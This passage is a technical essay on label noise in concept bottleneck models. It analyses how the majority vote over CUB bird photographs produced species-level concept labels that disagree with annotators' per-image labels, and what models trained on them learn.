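# Label noise from class-level concept annotations in interpretable models

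## Concept bottleneck models and concept labels shared by a whole class

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts human-readable concepts from an image, such as "black wing" or "cone-shaped bill", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The standard benchmark for these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that most of CUB's photographs of black terns show birds with black underparts, but a minority show birds with white underparts. Researchers usually train CBMs on a version of CUB that labels every black tern as having black underparts. That label is wrong for a tern with white underparts, so a model's correct prediction of white is counted as an error.

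This mistake comes from a processing step, not from an annotator. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) deliberately replaced image labels, which record what an annotator saw in each photograph, with one vector of class labels per species. They took a majority vote on each concept within a species and gave the winning value to all photographs of that species. Someone who reads a concept score presumably wants to know about the bird in the picture, but a class label describes the species.

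### The two stages, and how to train them

An image x has k concept labels, c = (c₁, …, cₖ), each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and a class y. A concept predictor g turns the image into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a class predictor f turns those into a predicted class, ŷ = f(ĉ). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the predicted concepts. Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, before the name existed, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by taking a standard image network, resizing one layer to exactly k units, and adding a penalty whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, so the score of a species is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant.

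They compared three ways of training the pair. *Independent* training fits g to predict c from x and, separately, fits f to predict y from the concept labels c. The class predictor then meets predicted concepts for the first time at test time. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f on the outputs of g, errors included, so that f can adapt to them. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

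task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much a concept error costs relative to a class error. With λ close to zero this is an ordinary classifier that ignores the concepts, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. For the birds Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01, which gave the best task accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high.

Those two accuracies are the usual yardsticks. Task accuracy is the share of images whose class the model predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of image–concept pairs on which the prediction matches the label. For n images and k concepts:

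concept accuracy = (number of pairs i, j with ĉᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ) / (n × k).

On held-out birds, the joint model of Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% task accuracy and 96.9% concept accuracy. Independent and sequential training both gave about 76% on the task and 96.6% on concepts. A standard network trained without concepts reached 82.5% on the task, only 2.4 percentage points above the joint model.

Concept accuracy needs more careful interpretation than task accuracy. Absent labels far outnumber present ones (Koh and colleagues put the average imbalance at about 1 to 9), so a model can get many labels right by predicting "absent". They weighted the training loss to counter this, but plain concept accuracy is unweighted. Concept accuracy also depends on which labels the researcher uses for c in the formula, which here were the class labels. A concept accuracy of 97% on CUB therefore measures agreement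 with the labels voted for each species, and a model is marked correct if it predicts "black" for the tern with white underparts.

### Interventions

The main attraction of a CBM is that a person can correct its concept predictions, which an end-to-end network does not make. An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one at test time and recomputes the class. If S is the set of corrected concepts, the model outputs ŷ = f(c̃), where c̃ takes the corrected values for the concepts in S and the predicted values for the rest. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist using a model that grades arthritis from x-rays. If the model predicts a bone spur and she sees that it is an image artefact, she can change that value, and f returns a new grade.

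For the birds, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert and corrected concepts in groups. They assumed that a person who looks at a wing can give its colour in one answer, which settles "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours together. In the sequential and joint models, f takes raw scores (logits) as input rather than zeros and ones, so they set each corrected score to the 5th percentile of that concept's training scores for "absent" or the 95th for "present". They took the expert's answers from the class-level concept labels, but set a concept to zero if the part it described was not visible in the photograph.

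This simulated expert would answer "black" for a black tern with white underparts. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their CUB intervention results are optimistic, because the set-up assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that birds of one species always share the same values. Shin and colleagues later used the black tern to test how assuming shared values affects a real minority of images.

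*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced a variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), that many later experiments also use. A CEM computes two vectors per concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and gives the class predictor their mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, where p is the predicted probability of the concept. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, so the class predictor receives just one of the two vectors. Because that vector is still computed from the image, it gives the class predictor more information than the score alone.

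### What the annotators recorded

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected the photographs for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* through Flickr's image search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then filtered them, leaving about 60 photographs for most species. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds. They fall into 28 groups, mostly the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part, and each group has several options (belly colour has 15). Treating each option as a yes-or-no question gives 312 binary attributes.

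For each photograph, one crowdworker, not a bird expert, answered all of this and gave a certainty score. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as 1 for an attribute the worker could not observe, 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for a definite judgement. The score matters because a 0 alone is ambiguous. A worker who sees that a tern's legs are not black records a 0, but so may a worker who cannot see the legs. The certainty score distinguishes these cases, which look identical in a table of zeros and ones.

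Wah and colleagues also recorded the position and visibility of 15 body parts in every image, taking the median over five workers. They did not combine attribute labels across workers in this way. They warned that part locations and attributes are "subject to a larger degree of annotation error and user subjectivity" than the species names. They also noted how much photographs within a species differ in lighting, background and pose, with some birds flying, some swimming and some half hidden by branches.

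### From image labels to class labels

Koh and colleagues had to deal with workers who labelled the same species differently. For example, some ticked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues used a four-step procedure to address this.

1. For each species and each of the 312 attributes, count the photographs in which the attribute is labelled present.
2. If that is more than 50% of the photographs, set the attribute to 1 for the species. Otherwise set it to 0.
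3. Copy the result to every photograph of the species.
4. Keep only the attributes that are present, after the vote, in at least 10 of the 200 species. This leaves 112.

The fourth step exists because a concept with very few positive examples is hard to learn. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the third step is approximate, since it assumes that all birds of a species share the same concept labels. They call this assumption "mostly true for this dataset", with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences between sexes and ages.

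There is a good statistical case for voting if all birds of a species share a concept. Suppose each worker labels it correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species, and a majority of 30 such workers is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the birds differ, a correct label for a white-bellied tern can be a minority vote, just like a careless worker's mistake, and we can't distinguish the two from the vote count.

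A small invented example of a vote shows both effects. Ten photographs of one species have image labels for three of the 112 concepts.

| Photographs | What they show | Black underparts | Grey wing | Black leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Dark bird, all parts in view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Dark bird; the worker took its grey wing for brown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 7 | Dark bird, legs out of sight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
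| 8, 9 | Bird with white underparts, all parts in view | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Bird with white underparts, legs out of sight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes for "present" | | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Class label for all ten | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The vote changes seven of the thirty labels. In photograph 5 it corrects the worker's error about the wing, as Koh and colleagues intended. In photographs 8, 9 and 10 it replaces a correct label with a false one, since these birds do not have black underparts. The new "black leg" labels in photographs 6, 7 and 10 are probably true of the birds, but the pictures do not show it, so a model can match these labels only by inferring leg color from something else. If "white underparts" were added as a concept, it would get three votes and a class label of 0, and the three pale birds would lose a correct label there too.

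In this toy example, the class labels agree with the image labels on 23 of 30 pairs, or 77%. These numbers are made up, but Saralajew and colleagues measured about 82% agreement on the real dataset.

The vote also fails to settle whether a belly is red or rufous unless more than half the workers choose the same colour. If four of ten workers tick only red, four only rufous and two only orange, no colour passes 50%, so the species ends up with none of the three, although every worker saw a reddish belly.

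*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the PyTorch Concepts software library for concept-based models, lists the 112 attributes that survived. None of them is a red or rufous colour, for any part of the body. The remaining colours are brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff, plus blue on the forehead and crown. Split votes may explain the missing reds, or fewer than ten species may have enough red on any given part. Either way, a CBM with these concepts has to recognise a scarlet tanager without a concept for red. The body shape "hummingbird-like" is gone too, though CUB includes Anna's, ruby-throated and rufous hummingbirds. Black underparts and white underparts both survived, which makes the black tern a clean example.

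After the vote, the dataset has at most 200 distinct concept vectors, one per species. Under independent training, the class predictor learns only from these vectors, so none of its training examples is a black tern labelled with white underparts. Later studies kept the vote. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the same 112 attributes and preparation for the CEM. Shin and colleagues criticise the vote but use it in their main experiments because it raises overall performance.

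### Knee x-rays, where the labels stayed with the image

Koh and colleagues did not treat voting as part of the method. They kept each image's own concept labels in their other dataset, which has 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The class is a four-level grade of arthritis severity, and the concepts are ten graded findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space at a particular place in the knee. Two knees with the same severity grade can have different findings.

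Two readers assessed joint space narrowing in the x-rays, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but a single reader assessed each of the other eight findings, just as a single annotator provided each label in CUB. The x-ray readers were radiologists, which is presumably why Koh and colleagues trusted individual readings of knees but not of birds. The initiative assessed most of the findings only in participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros for these findings, assuming that a person never found to have arthritis did not have its signs.

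If the bird procedure were applied to the knees, every x-ray of a given grade would get the same ten findings, and the whole dataset would contain four concept vectors. A model could then get every concept right by working out the grade first and deriving the findings from it, whereas a radiologist wants it to work out the grade from the findings. The bird dataset has the same problem, but it is harder to notice with 200 species and 112 concepts. Because the bird labels are shared by a whole species, the two concept scores in *Concept Bottleneck Models* are not measures of the same thing. The knee score measures the distance from what a reader recorded for that x-ray, while the bird score measures disagreement with the label that most photographs of the species got.

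## How often class labels and image labels disagree, and why

CUB still includes the image labels that the vote replaced, so anyone can count how often the two sets differ. Saralajew and colleagues compared them for the 112 concepts that CBM researchers use and found that the class label matched what the annotator recorded for the photograph on about 82% of image–concept pairs. The other 18% comes to about 20 disagreements per image, or nearly 240,000 across the dataset.

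### Calculating the agreement rate

Let aᵢⱼ be the image label of concept j in photograph i, and let mᵢⱼ be the class label that the photograph gets from its species. Let κᵢⱼ be the annotator's certainty score, from 1 (could not observe) to 4 (definite). Saralajew and colleagues pick a threshold t, ignore every pair with a certainty score below it, and compute:

agreement(t) = (number of pairs i, j with κᵢⱼ ≥ t and aᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ) / (number of pairs i, j with κᵢⱼ ≥ t).

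Agreement is about 82% when every pair counts (t = 1) and about 84% when only definite judgements count (t = 4). The stricter threshold keeps about 55% of the pairs, though one passage in the paper's appendix gives a figure nearer 50%.

The strict threshold keeps about 62 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph, and about 10 of those 62 disagree with the class label, so agreement is about 84%. The 50 or so dropped concepts contain the other 10 disagreements, so they agree about 80% of the time. Annotators who had doubts therefore contradicted the class label only a little more often than annotators who had none. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and not driven by low-confidence labels. They are right that removing doubtful labels barely helps, but a crowdworker can be certain and wrong, so the 84% figure does not rule out a large amount of annotator error.

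The vote itself limits how much disagreement is possible. Take one species and one concept, and let p be the share of the species' photographs in which the annotator marked the concept as present. The class label contradicts whichever group of photographs is smaller, so the rate of disagreement is

min(p, 1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. The overall 18% is the average of this quantity across species and concepts. In a species with 60 photographs, an average concept has about 11 photographs on the losing side of the vote. Concepts that every annotator reported contribute nothing to the average, so others must be much closer to an even split.

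Some of the 82% agreement would be expected by chance, because most labels in both sets are "absent" and two absent labels count as agreement. If each set independently marked 20% of pairs as present at random, the two sets would still agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of pairs. The agreement formula doesn't correct for this. That may be why Saralajew and colleagues describe the same two label sets as having a "structural mismatch" in one place and as "substantially consistent" in another.

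A model that reproduced every image label would have a concept accuracy of only 82% when scored against the class labels. The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained scored 96.9%, which is three or four errors per photograph. Since the annotator and the class label differ on about 20 concepts per photograph, the model must match the class label on at least 16 of them. Saralajew and colleagues infer that a model can score that far above 82% only by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts. This probably explains many of those 16 matches, but it's too strong as a general rule. If the annotator made a mistake and the class label is right, a model that predicts the concept from the correct part of the bird will also match the class label, and counting disagreements can't distinguish these cases.

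### Three causes of disagreement

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the mismatch to parts that the photograph does not show, to real variation that the vote removes, and to mistakes by annotators.

Pose, obstacles and low resolution can all hide a part. A tern floating on water does not show its legs, and a bird facing the camera may not show its tail. In one of the paper's two sample photographs, the class labels include a leg colour and a size that the annotator could not observe. (Size is hard to judge from a photograph when there is nothing nearby to compare the bird with.)

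Researchers disagree about the correct label when a part is hidden. Shin and colleagues treat the label as a fact about the bird. They argue that a black tern whose wing is out of view still has a black wing, so setting the concept to 0 is a mistake. Saralajew and colleagues argue that faithful reasoning from concepts requires the concepts to be visible in each image, which makes the label a description of the photograph and favours the annotator's 0. Both positions are reasonable, but a binary label can't serve both purposes because it has no value for "can't tell".

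The black tern also varies within its class, because its plumage changes with season and age. According to Cornell Lab's identification guide, *Black Tern Photo Gallery*, breeding adults have a black head, breast and belly. Nonbreeding adults have a mostly white head, and American Bird Conservancy's *About the Black Tern* adds that their underparts are white as well. Juveniles are white below, with a black skullcap. Adults moulting between plumages can be a mixture of black and white, so an annotator could defensibly mark either colour or both.

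Cornell Lab's black tern gallery has eight captioned birds: three breeding adults, two moulting adults, two juveniles and one nonbreeding adult. If these were the species' photographs in CUB, "black underparts" would get three clear votes out of eight and would need the votes of both moulting birds to pass 50%. The breeding birds were photographed from April to June, and all the others in July and August. The class label for the black tern therefore depends partly on which months Flickr users photographed terns in.

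A black tern in pale plumage can produce several disagreements, because CUB has separate colour concepts for the breast, belly and underparts. For each, the class labels can wrongly mark black as present and white as absent, so the bird's pale underside alone can account for six disagreements. The number in a particular photograph can therefore be far from the average of 20. It may be much lower for a breeding black tern with everything in view and much higher for a juvenile.

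In other species, the sexes look different. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, while females are streaked brown. A vote on this species gives both sexes the colours of the one photographed more often.

The remaining cause is annotator error. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, with no second annotator to catch mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the annotator recorded concepts for its body and tail. The worker may have guessed, or known what the rest of such a bird looks like, so the labels might be true of the bird even though the photograph doesn't show those parts.

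Some apparent errors are disagreements about words. Shin and colleagues describe the black tern as a species whose wing colour is "actually black". Cornell Lab describes the adult's wings as dark grey and the juvenile's as dark grey-brown. If the majority vote labelled the species' wings black, an annotator who marked "grey" contradicted the class label but matched Cornell Lab's description. The majority label may then be wrong for every photograph of the species, including those where the annotator agreed with it.

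### The direction of disagreement

Saralajew and colleagues found that in 64–65% of disagreements, the annotator marked the concept present and the class label is "absent". In the rest, the class label is "present" and the annotator did not mark the concept. The imbalance grows slightly at higher certainty thresholds. In an average photograph, about 13 concepts are present only in the image labels and about 7 only in the class labels, so annotators marked about six more concepts per photograph than the class labels contain.

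Saralajew and colleagues describe the larger group as cases where the image shows the concept, but more precisely they are cases where the annotator reported it. An annotator's report can differ from what the image shows, as it does for the photograph of the lone head.

The direction is useful evidence because different causes leave different traces. The table gives some invented cases.

| What happened | Image label | Class label | Where the concept is present |
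|---|---|---|---|
| The species usually shows its black legs, but this bird is sitting on them | Black leg: 0 | Black leg: 1 | Class label only |
| Most terns have black underparts, but this one has white | Black: 0, white: 1 | Black: 1, white: 0 | One disagreement of each kind |
| The annotator took a grey wing for a brown one | Grey: 0, brown: 1 | Grey: 1, brown: 0 | One disagreement of each kind |
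| Annotators of the species split between brown, buff and grey, and no colour passed 50% | This annotator's colour: 1 | All three colours: 0 | Image label only |

Hidden parts leave the image labels with fewer concepts than the class labels, which is the opposite of what Saralajew and colleagues found. Swapping one colour for another, whether because of different plumage or a mistake, doesn't change the number of concepts. The surplus in the image labels must come from concepts that annotators mark in some photographs of a species but in no more than half of them. Split votes, as in the last row, are an obvious source, because every photograph of the species has a colour that the class labels lack, and none lacks a colour that the class labels include.

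This makes it surprising that Saralajew and colleagues also call observability "a primary driver of annotation noise". Their own figures limit how much hidden parts can contribute directly. A hidden part can directly cause a disagreement only when the class label is "present" and the image label is "absent", which is the case for about 7 of the 20 disagreements per photograph. About 10 of the 20 have a certainty score of 4, and about 35% of those, or three to four, are also of this kind. An annotator who gave a 4 presumably could see the part. That leaves at most about four disagreements per photograph, or a fifth of the total, in which the annotator recorded "absent" because the part was out of view. This estimate relies on rounded percentages and on workers using the certainty scale as intended, but hidden parts could be the main direct cause only if there were large errors in either.

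Hidden parts can also change the outcome of the vote, making the class label 0 where some image labels are correctly 1. Suppose that a species has black legs, that they are visible in 24 of its 60 photographs, and that every annotator who can see them marks them correctly. If the zeros from the other 36 photographs count as votes for "absent", the concept gets 40% of the vote and the class label is 0. The 36 photographs without visible legs agree with that label, and the 24 with visible legs disagree with it, even though their annotators were certain. Poor visibility in the 36 photographs caused all 24 disagreements, but someone who looked only at the 24 would see black legs clearly and conclude just that the class label wrongly omits them.

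This effect could reconcile the claim about observability with the direction of disagreement, and it would also explain why filtering by certainty helps so little. The filter removes uncertain image labels from the comparison but leaves the class labels unchanged, including any that the vote had set to 0 because parts were hidden. The published figures do not settle whether this explanation is right, but one could test it by repeating the vote with only the photographs in which the annotator could see the part. If agreement on definite labels rose well above 84%, hidden parts would be the better explanation. If it stayed about the same, within-class variation and inconsistent annotators would be.

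### Which concepts agree least

The claim about observability rests mainly on a comparison between groups of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues sorted the concepts by the body part or property they describe, such as wing shape or bill colour. For each group they compared the rate of agreement with the share of labels that annotators had scored as not observable. Agreement was lowest for details that are hard to see, especially fine distinctions of shape and anything about the tail. Wing concepts also had high rates of non-visibility and lower agreement. Overall colour and size, which annotators could usually judge, agreed best. (Size appears on both sides of this story. It is among the best groups on average, although it was one of the hidden concepts in the sample photograph.)

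The pattern is consistent with visibility affecting agreement, but other differences between the groups could also produce it. Tails are easily hidden, but they are also small and hard to describe even in full view. A non-expert may not know a notched tail from a forked one, and would then make more mistakes on the concepts that are most often out of sight. Comparing groups can't separate these two effects. A fairer test would compare photographs within one group, for example by checking whether agreement on tail shape is higher when the tail is visible.

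The number of options in a group also affects its score. For many body parts, six colours remained after the vote. If an annotator picks one wing colour and the vote gave another, two of the six labels disagree and the other four match. If only two options remained, the same difference makes both labels disagree, and agreement on that photograph falls to zero. Groups with few options therefore tend to score lower even when annotators are equally reliable. This favours colour groups and may explain part of the gap between colour and shape.

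Neither problem undermines the practical finding that class labels misdescribe some concepts far more often than others. A CBM's prediction of "black underparts" is more likely to match the annotator's record than its prediction of a tail shape, but the overall agreement rate of 82% does not show this difference.

### Animals with Attributes 2 and medical datasets

Saralajew and colleagues studied only CUB and caution against treating their results as estimates for all CBM datasets. Whether other datasets have a similar mismatch depends first on how their concept labels were created.

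Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), another common benchmark for CBMs, has class labels by design, so all images of the same kind of animal share one attribute vector. It contains 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes such as colour, stripes, size and habitat. The dataset's home page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) credits the attribute table to two groups of cognitive scientists. Osherson, Stern and colleagues published theirs in "Default Probability" in 1991, and Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues followed in 2006. Computer vision researchers introduced the original Animals with Attributes dataset in 2009 and, according to its ISTA page, aligned its 50 classes with Osherson's table. The table gives a numeric value for each animal and attribute, and CBM experiments use a binary version.

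The core of the AwA2 attribute table is older than the image collection, and it records what is generally true of an animal rather than what a photograph shows. In CUB, annotators looked at each picture, and the researchers then overruled some of their labels. All the problems with hidden parts apply to AwA2, because the table gives a swimming animal the same legs as a standing one. Within-class variation may well be worse than in CUB, since a class such as "horse" includes black, white and brown animals. AwA2 also has attributes that a photograph can hardly show, such as "fierce". A picture of a killer whale at rest offers little evidence of fierceness, so a model can learn to predict "fierce" for it only by recognising the animal.

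Medical datasets usually label concepts separately for each case, as in the knee x-ray dataset. The Seven-Point Checklist dermatology dataset has 1,011 skin lesions in five diagnostic categories, with 19 binary concepts based on the signs that doctors look for. The White Blood Cell Attributes dataset has 10,298 microscope images in five classes, each labelled individually for 11 properties, such as cell shape and granule colour. Because no majority vote is taken across a class, images that differ from most of their class keep their own labels. These labels can still contain annotator errors, which a vote would help average out.

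A brief literature search found no count like the one for CUB for any other dataset. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used both CUB and AwA2, but they flipped labels at random at rates they chose, so their noise levels are not estimates of how many labels were already wrong.

The missing calculation would be easy for the medical datasets. A researcher could take a majority vote within each diagnosis and compute the average of min(p, 1 − p) to see how much a CUB-style vote would distort the labels. AwA2 would need new annotation, because it has no image labels to compare with the table. A random sample would be enough. If the true disagreement rate were near CUB's 18%, 2,000 image–attribute pairs would estimate it to within about two percentage points. The annotators would need a "can't tell" option, which they would probably use often for attributes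 like "fierce".

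## The theory of learning from class labels

In CUB, the annotator and the class label disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs, but this rate does not measure how often the class label is wrong. A simple probability model of the vote shows why, and a second calculation shows what a concept predictor learns from the resulting labels.

### A model of the vote

The following model is an original derivation, not a published result. Take one species and one concept, and let p be the true share of the species' photographed birds that have the concept. (The previous section used p for the share that annotators marked as present. That share is now q.) Suppose that each annotator makes a mistake with probability e, equally often in either direction and independently of the others. Annotators mark the concept as present when they correctly report a bird that has it, or when they make a mistake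 about a bird that does not, so

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, then 1 − 2e is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. With enough photographs, the vote therefore recovers the value that most of the birds have, even if the annotators often make mistakes. The class label is then wrong for the other birds, a share min(p, 1 − p) of the species, and better annotators would not reduce that share. If 60% of a species' birds have black underparts, a flawless vote gives a label that is wrong for the other 40%.

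With a limited number of photographs, the vote can also give the wrong result. Suppose 40% of a species' birds have a concept and annotators are wrong a quarter of the time. Then q = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 45%. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and the chance that 16 or more of 30 are marked "present" is about 23%. Without annotator errors, q would be 40% and the chance would be about 10%. When the vote is wrong, the class label is wrong for 60% of the birds instead of 40%.

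This matters only for concepts that annotators mark in about half of photographs. If they mark a concept in 30% of photographs, a majority vote over 30 photographs labels it present less than 1% of the time. The rule that Koh and colleagues used also leans slightly towards "absent", because it counts a 15 to 15 tie as absent. A concept that annotators mark 55% of the time is labelled absent in about 36% of such votes.

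The assumption that mistakes are equally common in both directions matters more. Let α be the chance that an annotator misses a concept that the bird has, and β the chance of marking one that it lacks. If α + β is below 1, the concept wins a large vote only when

p > (½ − β) / (1 − α − β).

Hidden parts mostly raise α. If annotators miss a concept 30% of the time and never invent one, the concept must be true of more than 71% of the birds to win the majority vote. In the earlier example, where black legs are visible in 24 of 60 photographs, α is 0.6 and the threshold is 125%, so the concept can't win. Shared misunderstandings, such as calling a dark grey wing black, are just as damaging, because adding photographs only makes the wrong colour more certain to win.

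### Why the disagreement rate does not identify its cause

Return to equal error rates and a vote that went the right way, and let v = min(p, 1 − p) be the share of birds for which the class label is wrong. An annotator disagrees with the class label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

d = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e.

Swapping v and e leaves this formula unchanged, so real variation among the birds produces the same disagreement as an equal amount of annotator error. The table shows three cases that all give 18% disagreement.

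| Birds that have the concept (p) | Annotator error (e) | Disagreement with the class label | Birds with a wrong class label | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 18% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 82% |
| 82% | 0% | 18% | 18% | 100% |

In the top row, the vote worked as Koh and colleagues intended, removing every mistake and introducing none. In the bottom row, it only introduced mistakes. CUB's overall 18% probably includes both kinds of cases.

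The last column shows what a second annotator would add. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². This probability depends only on the error rate e, so the agreement rate gives e, and the rate of disagreement with the class label then gives v. This calculation isn't possible for CUB, which has only one annotator per photograph.

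Two annotators are enough only because the model assumes equal error rates in both directions. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) conclude in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that, in general, recovering a true label with C possible values requires at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per image, which is three for a yes-or-no concept. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces an earlier proof by Liu and colleagues that two labels are too few and three are enough.

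Two annotators are not enough if the two error rates can differ, because there are then three unknowns (p, α and β) and two annotators provide only two independent facts, how often both mark the concept and how often just one does. In the middle row of the table, for example, both annotators mark the concept in 73% of photographs and exactly one does in 18%. The same percentages would result if only 64% of the birds had the concept and annotators never missed it but wrongly marked half of the birds without it. The class label would then be wrong for 36% of the birds instead of 10%. A third annotator would distinguish the two cases, but only by a small difference. All three would mark the concept in 65.6% of photographs if the label were wrong for 10% of the birds, and in 68.5% if it were wrong for 36%.

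Real annotators are also not fully independent. Two people looking at the same blurred wing may well make the same mistake, which would raise their agreement and make them seem more reliable than they are. An expert who examined a sample of the birds would avoid this problem, provided the photographs showed the relevant parts.

### The best possible concept predictor

The wrong labels affect what a concept predictor learns. Koh and colleagues trained their bird concept predictors with cross-entropy loss, which is −log ĉ when the label is "present" and −log(1 − ĉ) when it is "absent", where ĉ is the predicted probability. The derivation below applies a textbook property of this loss to class labels, and this application is original.

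Consider all the images that look like x, and let r be the share of them with the label "present". The average loss on these images is

−r log ĉ − (1 − r) log(1 − ĉ).

Its derivative is zero at ĉ = r, so the best prediction is the probability that the *label* is "present". If the labels are image labels, this probability is

ĉ(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(a = 1 | s, x),

where the sum runs over the species s, and a is the label that an annotator would give to this image. A class label, by contrast, is fixed as soon as the species is. Writing mₛ for the class label of species s gives

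ĉ(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · mₛ.

The image now appears only in P(s | x), the probability of each species. Under class labels, the best concept predictor therefore depends on the image only through the species.

Suppose a photograph shows a black tern with white underparts, and the bird's other features make it 95% likely to be a black tern. The remaining 5% is spread over species whose class label for black underparts is "absent". The best predictor under class labels gives "black underparts" a score of 0.95. If the white belly is clearly visible and annotators are wrong 10% of the time, the best score under image labels is 0.10.

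Under class labels, the belly can still affect the score for black underparts, because it is evidence about the species. If a white belly makes "black tern" less likely, the score falls. The bill or the background would matter just as much if it were equally informative about the species. Once the rest of the picture determines the species, changing the belly has no effect on the best score.

The species can still matter when concepts are labeled for each image. If a bird is sitting on its legs, the best score for "black leg" depends on how annotators label hidden parts. The score is close to zero if they record every hidden part as absent, but if they fill in what they know about the species, the best predictor has to use the species too.

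The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to recognise the species. It applies directly to the concept predictors in independent and sequential training, which minimise the concept loss alone. Joint training adds the class loss, which also rewards concept scores that encode the species. The weighting that Koh and colleagues used changes the scores but not the conclusion. If a "present" label counts w times as much as an "absent" one, the best score becomes wr / (wr + 1 − r), which under class labels still depends only on the species. With w = 9, roughly the average imbalance in CUB, a concept gets a score of 0.5 when the chance of a "present" label is 10%.

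A network that cannot use the whole image may behave differently. If a predictor receives only the belly, its best score for "black underparts" is the share of similar-looking bellies that carry the label. If 3% of white bellies belong to species labelled black, the pale tern scores 0.03, which is correctly low even though its label is wrong. Class labels can therefore train a good belly detector when other species supply enough correct examples and the network has no easier way to predict the label. When the whole bird is visible, however, a predictor that uses only the belly has a higher loss than one that uses the species.

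### The lookup solution

In the extreme case, a model recognises the species and copies that species' row from the table of class labels. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this lookup solution reaches 100% concept accuracy without inspecting the concepts in the image, as long as the model gets the species right.

A lookup can also score well when the species is sometimes wrong. The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained without concepts named the right species for 82.5% of the test birds. If someone attached the table of class labels to it, every concept would match for those birds. For the other 17.5%, the table would return the labels of a wrong species, usually a similar one. If the wrong species shared 82% of its labels with the right one, overall concept accuracy would be

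0.825 + 0.175 × 0.82 ≈ 96.9%,

the same as the joint CBM's. This is an original calculation, and 82% is the overlap needed to match the CBM, not a measured value. It doesn't seem demanding, given the 68% that the earlier chance calculation gave for unrelated labels. The calculation does not establish that the joint CBM works like a lookup, which is a matter for tests of the visual evidence, but it does mean that 96.9% concept accuracy can't rule it out.

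The bottleneck does not stop a model from recognizing the species and looking up its concepts, because distinguishing 200 species takes only eight binary digits and a concept vector has 112. Some researchers force concept scores to be exactly 0 or 1, because intermediate values such as 0.63 can carry leakage, meaning class information that the named concepts do not express. Saralajew and colleagues note that this is not enough with class labels, because a vector of zeros and ones can still identify the species. A CBM could then predict the species from the image, the concepts from the species, and the species again from the concepts, so its concept scores would add nothing to the classification.

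When models are scored against image labels, a species lookup no longer gets a perfect score, but it keeps some of its advantage. With flawless species recognition, it would match CUB's annotators about 82% of the time, the measured agreement between the class and image labels. A model that reported each bird's true state might do better, but how much better depends on the annotators' error rate, which is unknown. Such a model would match 90% of the image labels under the values in the middle row of the earlier table, but only 82%, the same as the lookup, under those in the top row.

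### Class labels and the standard noise models

Researchers who study wrong labels usually choose among three models of how the errors arise. *Independent flips*, also called symmetric noise, give every label the same chance of being wrong. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this model in its noise experiments, flipping each training concept label with a fixed probability.

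*Class-dependent* noise allows the error rate to vary with the true label. "Class" here means the true value of the label being predicted, which for a concept is "present" or "absent", not the bird's species. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at the same rate whatever the angle or background of the picture.

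Under *instance-dependent* noise, the error rate also varies with the image; for example, a blurred x-ray is harder to label than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts this with the two simpler models, in which the error rate does not depend on the properties of individual examples.

A single equation from Zhu, Zhang and Ren covers all three. Let η(x) be the true probability that the concept is present in image x. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance that a true "present" gets the label "absent", and ρ₋(x) the chance of the opposite error. The probability of a "present" label is then

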